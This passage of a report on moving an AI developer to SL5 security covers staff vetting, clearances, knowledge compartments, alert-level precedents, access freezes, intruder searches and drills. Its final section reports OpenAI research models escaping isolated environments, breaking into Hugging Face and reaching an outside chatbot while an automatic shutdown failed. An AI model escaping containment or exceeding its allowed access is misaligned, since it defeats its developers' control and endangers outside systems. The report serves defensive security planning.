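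Stored data isn't necessarily clean, because an attacker may have planted something in it years ago. But if the company records which data each model was trained on, and later finds a poisoned source, it can look up which models learned from it. Those records have to cover the models the company is training today, because moving a model into an enclave won't remove a hidden behavior it has already learned.

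## Preparing people: vetting, access and working habits

A company with a secure building, protected chips and reviewed software still needs people to run them, and a few of those people will be able to copy or destroy the weights. Preparing staff is one of the slowest parts of an upgrade. Background checks have to wait for answers from courts, former employers and references, and spending more money speeds this up very little. Experienced security engineers are hard to hire and need vetting too. Researchers have to agree to work more slowly. People who have already left also know some of the company's secrets.

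### Five sensitivity levels

In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues give every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary access to company systems, to SenL-5, for custodians who handle model weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in between.

| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring afterward | What the person agrees to |
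|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form and basic background checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Closer | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with references | Closer still | Also giving notice of travel and following two-person rules |
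| SenL-5 | Also interviews, as at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also custodians' procedures and restrictions after leaving |

The form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US government clearance applicants. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. At the 13-month interval, a company with 200 custodians would do about 185 repeat checks a year.

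Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in Red Zones, the secured areas where staff can reach protected information. Anyone below SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit.

The rule for rooms could require far more SenL-5 staff than the work on the weights does. The draft allows access to even the wider network only from Red Zones. Read literally, it would require a thousand researchers in a San Francisco office to either hold SenL-5 or work beside an escort all day. If one escort could watch ten people, that office would need 100 escorts on every shift. A later version may well relax this for offices, but until then a company should plan to vet more people at the top level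 than just its weight custodians.

### How long a government clearance takes

US government clearances offer the best public evidence of how long thorough vetting takes. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, gives these recent averages for defense contractors' staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
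| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These totals, about six and a half months and eight months, both exceed an activation time of three to six months. Moving and testing took another five months in the earlier worked schedule, so a company that waited for the trigger before requesting Top Secret clearances would need about 13 months. It would probably need longer, because these are averages and the move has to wait for the slowest essential person. A company can request clearances only if it has classified government work that requires them, and they are generally open only to US citizens.

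Some official figures are much lower, but they cover only the investigation, which is the middle stage of the process, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret. The whole process took 227 days for the fastest 90 percent of contractors' Top Secret cases in late 2025, according to an earlier article by ClearanceJobs (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has also found that the clearance statistics contain errors and omit some of the time spent in the starting stage.

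AI may shorten the wait. In June 2026, the agency that runs most of the investigations said AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if AI cut the Top Secret investigation to one day, the total wait would still be 147 days, because the decision is now the longest stage. The queue is also growing. The Performance Accountability Council counted 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June.

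The government copes partly by letting people start work after a preliminary decision, while the full investigation continues. About 80 percent of the workers it vets start this way. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow provisional access with extra safeguards.

Provisional access is dangerous if nobody withdraws it when someone fails a check. Auditors found that the US airport security agency had failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. A developer could avoid this by making provisional access expire automatically unless someone confirms that the person has passed. Staff with provisional access could work on the wider network but not in a Weight Enclave, where a single lapse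 could lead to the theft of the company's weights.

### What a private employer may do

Private vetting avoids the wait for government vetting, but the law limits what a company can ask, record and keep secret. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person the nature of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

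That requirement reasonably protects ordinary job applicants, but it makes it hard to check quietly whether someone has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that the requirement can stop companies from doing such checks at all, because a suspected spy could read the results.

Other laws affect what happens after hiring. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which intelligence agencies rely on. California does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a departing custodian can usually join a rival the next day, though they can still agree to keep secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in both states as an unsolved problem.

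US export rules also complicate employing foreign staff, because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rules affect fewer people than that, since they exempt citizens and permanent residents, but a developer could still suddenly lose access to essential staff.

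In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its foreign employees, and the department lifted the restriction 18 days later. A developer should check now whether it could run its secure site for a month without its foreign staff. It can't solve the problem by hiring only Americans, because US law generally forbids choosing staff by citizenship or national origin unless another law or a government contract requires it.

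Just Security recommends a written plan, like those defense contractors already use, that sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about travel, contacts and financial ties to certain countries. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would get the deepest review. Some people would still need an individual export license and would have to stay off the controlled work until they received it.

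Companies with offices abroad face further rules. In the European Union, for example, a private employer can use criminal records only where EU or national law allows it. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what would count as equivalent screening for foreign citizens and foreign offices. The simplest option for a company in a hurry is to keep custodian jobs in one country whose law it has already reviewed.

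### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether these levels are strong enough for SL5.

There are good reasons to doubt company vetting. A company can't search intelligence files or ask a friendly foreign service about a candidate. A candidate who lies on a company's form usually risks only losing the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe states training their own agents to become strong candidates long before choosing a target. Such a person could have a real degree, a clean record and honest references. An employee who was trustworthy when hired may later come under pressure, for instance through threats to relatives abroad.

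But government vetting fails too. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, both among RAND's examples of insiders, held US clearances and spied for well over a decade. A private employer sees its staff every day, can vet foreign researchers whom the clearance system would exclude, and can start without waiting for an agency or a new law.

The Montes and Hanssen cases show that people with clearances can still be spies, but they don't show that a company could vet its staff as well without clearances. A developer defending against a leading state should assume that at least one person who passed its vetting is working for someone else. It makes sense to seek government help with vetting the few custodians, for whom it matters most, and to limit what any one employee can do.

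Nuclear power plants offer a precedent for combining the two. Operators vet their own staff, but under federal rules and with access to federal records. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, requires operators to fingerprint everyone who will have unescorted access and lets them obtain FBI criminal histories through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's rules add checks on identity, employment and credit, a psychological assessment, and a duty to watch for worrying behavior at work. Workers can see and correct their FBI record before an operator refuses them access.

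IFP cites the commission as a precedent for exempting AI developers from parts of employment law. AI developers have no equivalent of Section 149, and a company can't count on Congress passing one during a six-month activation. Nuclear vetting would miss a well-prepared agent with no criminal record, so a similar law for AI would also need to provide for counterintelligence checks.

### Cutting direct access to the weights

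Since no vetting is fully reliable, it matters how many people can reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance of working for a thief, independently of the others. These are the chances that the group contains at least one such person, or the two needed to defeat a two-person rule:

| People with access | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 percent | 1.7 percent |
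| 200 | 87 percent | 60 percent |

A two-person rule therefore helps much more in a small group. The real risk may be higher, because a state that has recruited one person can use that person to find a second. Assigning partners at random makes it harder for the two recruits to work together.

This supports the experts in RAND's 2024 study who wanted to cut access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut was unworkable, and staffing shows why. Keeping two custodians in a room day and night takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten people once leave is included. Three such rooms would need about 30 people, not counting those who manage keys or repair storage. A very small group also gives a spy fewer people to target, and a few resignations could leave the company unable to run its site.

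Much of the dispute depends on what counts as access. A researcher who runs an experiment on the model doesn't need to be able to copy it. A developer could aim for a few dozen people who can copy the weights and hundreds who can use them through restricted tools. It has to build those tools before the crisis, in roughly this order:

1. List every person, program and AI agent that can read the weights.
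2. Remove those that haven't used that access in the past three months.
3. Ask the remaining people what they do with the weights, and build tools that do the common jobs without exposing the files.
4. Replace permanent access with permission that lasts a few hours and needs a second person's approval.
5. Vet everyone who still needs direct access to the highest level.

Vetting people last saves time because the company may then have to vet 30 people to that level instead of 300. AI agents belong on the list because a coding assistant with broad access can reveal restricted work to users who aren't allowed to see it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn.

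### Knowledge that has already spread

A company can withdraw someone's access to a file, but it can't remove their knowledge of how to train a better model. In a July 2026 report on this kind of knowledge, known as algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts. Thirty-eight came from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak.

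The experts considered human spying the most serious threat. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, because success depends more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in casual conversation.

The main defense is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) make this division increasingly strict:

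| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Some of the added demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Basic security rules |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training and a formal process for leaving |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists and code names | Behavior monitoring; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, so no insider can get everything | Review of publications; remote work only from approved places |
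| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work on these projects; possibly living on site |

Moving up these levels late leaves a gap that money can't close. If 400 people know a company's training method and 15 percent of them leave each year, about 110 will have left after two years. If the company then adopts ISL4, the new rules won't apply to those 110, and the other 290 will still know the whole method.

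Old methods become less valuable to a thief as algorithms improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same performance takes an eighth of the computing power after two years. A company can't recover knowledge that has already spread, but it could have much of its most valuable knowledge compartmentalized by 2028 if it starts with new projects now.

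Compartmentalizing work hinders research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts largely agreed about how burdensome the strictest measures would be but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. An easy way to start is to decide, before each new project, who needs to know how all of it works.

### The security team and the researchers

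An SL5 team needs people who understand chips, radio emissions, suppliers, secure buildings and foreign spies, as well as ordinary network security. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists experience building SL5 environments as relevant background, but hardly anyone can have it yet. Most candidates will come from intelligence agencies, defense contractors and large technology companies, which want to keep them.

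People chosen for a job may have to wait for clearance before they can start. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If a developer takes four months to recruit a specialist, eight to vet them and six to teach them its systems, the specialist will be ready after 18 months. Contractors can fill some gaps, but Thiergart and colleagues want outside developers to have sensitivity levels too. A company should therefore hire at least one experienced person in each specialty well before the trigger, who can later train existing engineers and direct contractors.

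The team also needs people to follow up on alerts from monitoring. In one quarter of 2026, the government's backlog of continuous-vetting alerts needing investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000. A developer will have far fewer, but each one could lead to a colleague's suspension, so security staff need lawyers and personnel managers to help judge them.

The researchers' cooperation matters just as much. If the company announces strict new rules in the week of the trigger, some researchers will resign and take what they know to a competitor. It is better to explain the rules when hiring and have people in sensitive jobs sign, in advance, an agreement that takes effect on activation. Thiergart and colleagues already want staff to renew their access agreements every year, and the company could ask for this signature at the same time.

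It is easier to sign a form agreeing to the rules than to work under them, so the company should also have one research team try them for a month. It could give the team extra computing power and engineers to help get code approved, and measure how much the rules slow its work. Staff should know what the company monitors and have a protected way to report concerns, especially if they can no longer publish or talk freely outside. Anyone who finds the conditions unacceptable can then move to less sensitive work while there is still time to vet a replacement.

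## Carrying out the change and rehearsing it

In the earlier worked schedule, a developer whose building, equipment and staff are ready still needs five months after the trigger to move its work and test the result. During that time, people who have never done the job will handle the company's most valuable files, possibly while an intruder watches. They will do it better if they have practiced a written procedure. Ports, chemical plants and military bases have long had such procedures for raising their security, and an AI company can borrow parts of them.

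### Alert levels in other fields

The U.S. Coast Guard has three Maritime Security (MARSEC) levels. Level 1 is the minimum that ports and ships maintain at all times. Level 2 adds measures while the risk is higher than usual, and Level 3 adds more for a limited period when a security incident is probable, imminent or has happened. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maritime Security (MARSEC) Level coordination and implementation* gives a port facility 12 hours to put the additional measures in place after it learns that the level has risen. Ships have no fixed deadline, but the Code requires them to comply "without undue delay."

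The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was less exact with high-risk chemical plants, whose security it began regulating in 2007. Plants had to plan extra measures for periods of elevated threat, which DHS guidance defined as orange and red, the top two colors on the five-color national alert scale then in use. At orange, a plant might open fewer gates and patrol its fences more often. At red, it might admit only essential staff and search every vehicle. DHS expected the riskiest plants to reach the higher level of security "very quickly" and the least risky in "a reasonable time period," but an inspector would find such vague deadlines hard to enforce.

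A developer that ties its plan to a government alert level should also have its own trigger, in case the scale changes or the agency loses its authority. Both happened with the chemical program. The government replaced the color scale in 2011, but the program's guidance still referred to it nine years later, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020). GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that the program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023 and that the program then ended. CISA, which ran it, had 214 people working on chemical security in fiscal year 2024 and 52 a year later. The agency can no longer require plants to carry out their security plans, according to its *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 1-7*.

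US military bases use five force protection conditions: Normal, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. The Department of Defense's *DoD Antiterrorism (AT) Standards* (2006) describes them as a commander's main way to carry out decisions about protection against terrorism. Charlie applies when an attack is likely, and Delta when one has happened or is imminent. At the Defense Logistics Agency, Charlie triggers plans to keep essential work going, and Delta limits entry mainly to essential staff (Brimage-Gray, *FPCON 101*, 2024).

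All three systems specify the extra measures in advance, so nobody has to invent them in an emergency. They also state who declares the level. For instance, in January 2020 CISA told chemical plants that it was monitoring the intelligence and would inform them if they needed to activate their elevated-threat measures. Officials closer to the danger can often raise the level themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the Coast Guard officer responsible for a port raise the level there in an emergency. A developer could let its head of security raise the level for one data center without waiting for the chief executive.

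The measures themselves are less useful to a developer. For Level 3, the Code of Federal Regulations lists armed guards, patrol boats and pier inspections. A port can add these within hours because the port itself stays the same. Moving to SL5 means rebuilding the computing system in a new place, and adding guards at the old site would do nothing about an intruder already on its network.

### Alert levels for computer networks

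One military system did involve rebuilding. U.S. Strategic Command's *Department of Defense DoD Information Operations Condition INFOCON System Procedures* (2006) assumes that a determined intruder will always get into a networked system. Administrators therefore keep a record of each machine in a known good state, called a baseline, and restore the machine to it every 180 days at the lowest level and every 15 days at the highest.

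Strategic Command also had its administrators rehearse the next level's rebuilding work offline, and encouraged commanders to raise the level for short periods as practice. It advised keeping spare equipment ready, because staff can rebuild a spare while the original machine keeps working. A level did not count as achieved until staff had kept up the extra work consistently. These practices suit an AI developer, although restoring an existing network is much easier than moving to one with different chips and rules.

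The military's more recent system, Cyber Protection Conditions (CPCON), cuts off less important services so that attackers have fewer ways in. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (Timmons, Lukaszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that network operators mostly carry out these changes by hand, interpret them differently and report their own compliance. The researchers' prototype sends the same instructions to every part of a network and checks the result. In one test, it blocked web traffic to a less important part of the network, scanned that part to confirm the block, and only then marked the order as verified.

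Using a test network of three laptops, Timmons and colleagues showed that a computer can check whether a new level is really in force. They did not time human operators doing the same job, so they did not show how much time this saves. For a developer, the checking is probably more useful than the speed, since a team under pressure may report a measure as finished when they have switched it on but not confirmed that it works.

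### Declaring the level and freezing access

A developer's procedure could have eight steps. Some of them overlap, and the search for intruders continues throughout.

| Step | Main choice | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the level | The whole company, or only systems connected to the weights | Teams disagree about which rules apply |
| Freeze risky access | Cut off everyone, or only the riskiest routes | The list of exceptions keeps growing |
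| Search for intruders | Watch them, or shut them out at once | The search misses traces planted to test it |
| Move the most sensitive work | Copy the old systems, or rebuild them | Staff bring over old disks to save time |
| Destroy surplus copies | Before or after all the work has moved | Someone finds a copy that isn't in the inventory |
| Restore other work | Hold to the standard, or allow exemptions | Exemptions outlast their expiry dates |
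| Test | Fix every fault first, or open on time | Managers shorten the tests to meet the deadline |
| Stay or step down | Set an end date, or set conditions | Nobody can say what would justify a lower level |

The declaration should be a short written order that names the models and systems it covers, the measures now in force and the conditions for ending them. It should cover the servers that hold the weights and the systems that manage passwords, keys and software updates, because an intruder could use those systems to reach the weights. A company-wide order is easy to understand but disrupts people who have nothing to do with the weights. U.S. Strategic Command gave each part of the military 24 hours to acknowledge a change of level, and a developer could use the same deadline to find teams that missed the message.

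The company freezes access within hours. Cutting off everyone closes the most routes at once, but it may crash training runs and lock out the people who have to carry out the move. Cutting only the riskiest routes, such as remote logins and contractors' accounts, is less disruptive, but the company has to know which routes those are. Strategic Command told commanders to block as little as possible, to avoid what it called a "self-imposed denial of service."

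A developer has more reason to block too much access than too little, since it can restart a training run but can't get stolen weights back. It could suspend all direct access to the weights and all new copying of them, while customers keep using the model through the existing service. It would then restore access one job at a time, as OpenAI did with its research computers in 2026. The team carrying out the move needs accounts that don't depend on the old login system, which an intruder may control.

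### Looking for intruders already inside

An intruder who sees the declaration may decide to steal the weights that day. The company should therefore begin the search quietly and limit outgoing data before most employees hear about the upgrade.

If the search finds an intruder, the security team has to choose between watching them and shutting them out. Watching may reveal the intruder's other ways in, which they could use to return if the team closed only one. But the intruder could steal the weights while the team watches. Watching makes sense only if the team has already cut off the intruder's routes to the weights. Otherwise, it should shut the intruder out immediately, even though it may learn less.

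The INFOCON procedures describe how to look for intruders by comparing a machine with its baseline. Intruders usually change something, such as adding an account, raising its privileges, installing a program or altering the settings, and these changes are much easier to find by comparison than on their own. The comparison will also turn up many legitimate changes that nobody recorded, so a company should start keeping baselines now. If it waits until the week of the trigger, it will mostly find its own unrecorded changes.

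Three kinds of intruder can pass this check:

- Someone who was already inside when the company recorded the baseline will be part of it.
- Someone using an employee's real password, or an employee who is working for a thief, may not need to change anything. Finding them depends on access logs and on people noticing odd behavior.
- Someone who controls the core of the operating system can make an altered machine look normal. Strategic Command's answer at its highest level was to stop searching and reload the software on key servers.

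A search that finds no intruder can't show that there is none. To measure how well the search works, a separate team can plant harmless traces like those an intruder would leave. If the searchers find 7 out of 10 planted traces, they would probably miss at least 3 in 10 real ones, because a leading state hides its traces better than a company's own testers do.

Before reloading a machine, staff should copy its disks so that investigators can examine them later. If the server held the model's weights, the copies may contain them too, so they need the same protection as the model and should be listed in the inventory. Police may also want the company to leave machines untouched. Strategic Command let commanders forgo a law enforcement response when they needed a system back quickly, but a developer with spare servers could set the suspect machines aside and keep working on the spares.

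### Moving the work and destroying old copies

Copying whole systems into the secure environment is the fastest way to move them, but it may bring an intruder along. Rebuilding them from reviewed source code takes longer but leaves most hidden changes behind. Because the search can't rule out an intruder, the company should rebuild everything it can. Staff should also get new passwords, keys and computers for the secure environment.

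The weights are an exception, because nobody can rebuild them without training the model again. The team should store them in a file format that holds only numbers, since some common formats can also contain code. It should then check the file against a fingerprint that the company recorded when training ended.

If the team practices with drills, the real move can begin with the storage and keys for the most dangerous model, followed by the few jobs that the company can't do without. Starting with the simplest work would also give the team practice, but it would leave the most sensitive work exposed the longest.

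The new environment doesn't protect a model while old copies remain elsewhere. It is better to set a deletion date for those copies in advance, and pause any work that hasn't moved by then, than to wait until every team has moved. Managers will want to wait so that no work stops, but then the slowest team determines when the model is safe. Before deleting the old copies, the company should confirm that the model runs correctly in the new environment and that a second secure site holds a backup.

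If the old copies are encrypted, deleting the keys makes them unreadable within minutes, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the keys. Destroying the drives is slower but works even if someone has. For the most dangerous models, the company can delete the keys first and destroy the drives over the following weeks.

Neither method deals with copies that nobody remembers. Biologists have a way of estimating how many animals they failed to count, and it works here too. Suppose two teams search separately for copies of the weights. One finds 40, the other finds 36, and 30 of these are the same copies. The estimated total is

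40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48.

Together the teams found 46 different copies, so they probably missed about two. The true number missed could well be higher, because the formula assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss a copy on an old test server.

### Restoring other work and testing

Once the old copies are gone, other work can return as it meets the new standard. Some teams will ask for temporary exemptions, such as permission to use an unreviewed program for two weeks. Refusing every request may stop important work for a trivial reason. But exemptions tend to become permanent, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date, after which the system blocks the program automatically. Some work may never need to return, and leaving it out makes the secure environment easier to defend.

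For the final test, an attack team could try to steal a dummy file the size of the model weights, first as outsiders and then with an ordinary employee's access. Other staff could set off an alarm to time the guards' response, replace a broken chip with a spare, and check that the system still refuses unsigned code after a power failure.

The tests will find faults, and the company may have promised to be ready by a certain date. Fixing every fault before opening may keep work on hold for months, but opening with a serious security hole makes the upgrade pointless. Before the tests begin, the head of security should list the kinds of fault that must be fixed before opening. The list should include anything that could let the model weights out, while faults that only slow people down can be fixed later.

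### How long to stay and how to step down

MARSEC Levels 2 and 3 are temporary by definition, but military practice shows how easily a raised level can become permanent. According to Brimage-Gray, the Defense Logistics Agency's baseline has stayed at Bravo, two steps above the minimum, since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency's director can raise the level but can't lower it below that baseline.

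A developer may also have to stay at the higher level for a long time, because a dangerous model doesn't become safe after a few weeks without an incident. Shaw Air Force Base (2024) tells its commanders to make sure they can sustain Charlie measures for as long as the threat lasts. DHS suggested that chemical plants plan both a short-term response and a cheaper one for long periods. For an AI company, ten custodians working long shifts might be enough for the first three weeks. After that, it would need about 30 on normal shifts, as in the earlier staffing example, or tired custodians would start to make mistakes.

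An end date reassures staff, but it has no connection to how dangerous the model is. Conditions are a better basis for stepping down. These could be:

- New evidence shows that the trigger was a false alarm.
- A model with the same dangerous abilities is freely available, so stealing this one would gain a thief little.
- The company has retired the model and destroyed its weights.

This list excludes a competitor's lower security. It also excludes a year without a known attack, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for longer than that. The company should review the conditions every three months so that it doesn't keep the higher level only out of habit.

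Under the military's 2006 procedures, lowering the level normally canceled all the extra measures at once. A developer should instead lift its own measures in stages, starting with those that are hardest on people and easiest to restore, such as limits on travel. It should move the weights back to an ordinary network last, because it can't be sure of finding every copy people make there. One person should be able to raise the level alone, but lowering it should take two people, at least one of whom isn't responsible for the product's revenue.

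### Drills that produce numbers

DHS describes a tabletop exercise as an informal, stress-free discussion with no time pressure. Such a discussion is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it can't show how long the plan would take. For that, people have to do the work while someone times them.

| Drill | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Every three months | Hours from the first evidence to a signed declaration |
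| Access freeze | Every three months | Minutes until only approved people and programs can reach the weights, and how many accounts the freeze missed |
| Search for intruders | Twice a year | Share of planted traces that the team finds |
| Search for copies | Twice a year | Share of planted dummy files that the team finds, and real copies missing from the inventory |
| Moving one real workload | Every two months at first | Days until it runs properly with no exemptions |
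| Full rehearsal | Once a year | Output lost and rules broken while one team works at the higher level for a month |

The workload drill is the most useful. A workload is a job that people depend on, such as testing new versions of a model, along with its code, data and users. The team moves it into the secure environment from scratch and measures how long it takes until its users can do their normal work there. To avoid exposing the best model, the team can practice with an older model of similar size. Someone outside the team should pick the workload at random, because the team would probably choose an easy one. Outside observers would make the results more credible to people who don't trust the company.

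Some drills should come without notice. Strategic Command suggested raising levels at random times so that an enemy couldn't infer from a raised level that an operation was coming. Frequent drills would also make it harder for a spy to recognize when a company really has a dangerous model.

### Estimating activation time from the drills

Suppose a company's five workload drills took 8, 9, 10, 12 and 21 days. The average is 12 days and the median is 10. The company should use the average, because a real move will include slow workloads too.

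Let N be the number of workloads to move, t the average days for each, k the number of teams and r the number of workloads that the security reviewers can approve each day. If F is the time for declaring the level and freezing access, and V the time for final testing, then activation takes roughly

A = F + max(N × t ÷ k, N ÷ r) + V.

Five teams moving 40 workloads, at 12 days each, take 40 × 12 ÷ 5 = 96 days. But if the reviewers can approve only two workloads a week, approval takes 20 weeks, or 140 days. With 7 days at the start and 30 for testing, the total is 177 days. That is about five days short of six months, and the reviewers would probably spend those days waiting for the first workload.

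Hiring more move teams wouldn't help this company. If it doubled the number of reviewers, approvals would take 70 days, the moves would become the slower part, and the total would fall to 133 days. Drills that move one workload at a time would never reveal the queue for approval, so the company should run a drill that moves several together at least once a year.

The company can save even more time by deciding which work may stop. If only 8 of the 40 workloads are essential, approving them takes 28 days and the total is 65 days. The company could then delete the old copies and have the higher level in force, while the other 32 workloads stay switched off until they are approved. It should report both this total and the total for all 40 workloads, because 65 days is a realistic activation time only if its managers have agreed in writing to stop the other 32.

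Five drills are too few for a reliable average. If the true average were 18 days instead of 12, the 133-day plan would take 181. A real upgrade will also strain people in ways that separate drills don't. DHS warned chemical plants that plans that work in exercises can fail in a real emergency, because several may rely on the same guards or police officers. At an AI company, the freeze, the search and the move may all depend on the same few engineers. The company can check by writing a name beside every task and adding up each person's hours. If one storage engineer has 70 hours of work in the first week, the estimate is wrong even if the drills went well.

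## What happened when organisations had to raise security fast

Drills only approximate a real upgrade, in which people work against a deadline and something unexpected usually breaks. Four real cases, none of them a move to SL5, give a better idea of how long one takes. OpenAI tightened its research systems in 2026 after its own models broke into another company. Anthropic put a stricter standard into effect in May 2025, after long preparation. US nuclear sites had to plan for stronger attackers after September 11, 2001. Microsoft began overhauling its security after Chinese hackers stole one of its keys.

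### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused any research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then decided case by case which workloads could resume and which needed changes first.

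OpenAI was still doing this when it had to deal with Astra, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical finding, and it announced this the next day. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

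| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses risky work on its research computers |
| August 7 | It announces that Astra may be Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter controls |
| August 18 | It discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical; some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
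| September 20 | A research model gets limited internet access, which leads to a second pause |
| October 1 | The second pause ends |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes its standing rules for research and release |

The August measures included stronger isolation for any job that ran model-written code, and network controls designed to prevent a single break-in from reaching the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and began using its own models to attack the new boundaries. It extended its monitoring to far more of its research, and the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the research it monitored.

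OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order made sense because the company was mainly worried about what its models might do.

The large run restarted 21 days after the August 7 announcement, but the work took longer than that. OpenAI had begun treating the July events as a security incident on July 5, almost eight weeks before the restart, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Other work was still waiting when the large run restarted. OpenAI's posts from August and September don't include the number of workloads or the time each one took, so another developer can't use them to estimate how long its own move would take.

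Better preparation could have saved some of those weeks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even one the company never planned to release. But OpenAI defined the stronger requirements for its research systems only in the weeks after the July incident, while already putting them in place. It could have written them a year earlier, when no paused training run depended on them.

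OpenAI could also have used more of the protection it already had. It said later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. Its monitoring had concentrated on the research it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The company had guarded some of its experiments less closely than its products, even though the experiments involved models that had not finished safety training.

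### The second pause

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, another research model escaped a training environment that was supposed to be offline and reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

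That was far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allowed for ruling out a false alarm. The monitoring worked, but the company had not made sure that an alert would stop a run. It could have found this problem in a drill by setting off a false alert on a real run and timing how long the run continued.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and added two independent layers of blocking. It did not let the model involved resume and planned a fresh training run instead. On September 28, it also delayed the release of a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

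The published accounts disagree about when the second pause began. OpenAI later dated it from September 20, the day of the incident. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. Perhaps OpenAI stopped some work at once and the rest five days later. The difference affects any estimate, based on this case, of how quickly a company can decide. A developer can avoid the same doubt by recording when each order was given and when it took effect.

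The two pauses are evidence that competition does not always stop a company from interrupting valuable work. OpenAI itself acknowledged that the new controls had caused great cost and delay. But both pauses followed incidents that embarrassed the company, and even the Astra decision came only a month after the Hugging Face break-in. A warning that came without a recent incident or public pressure would be a harder test of whether managers would pause work.

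### The rules OpenAI kept

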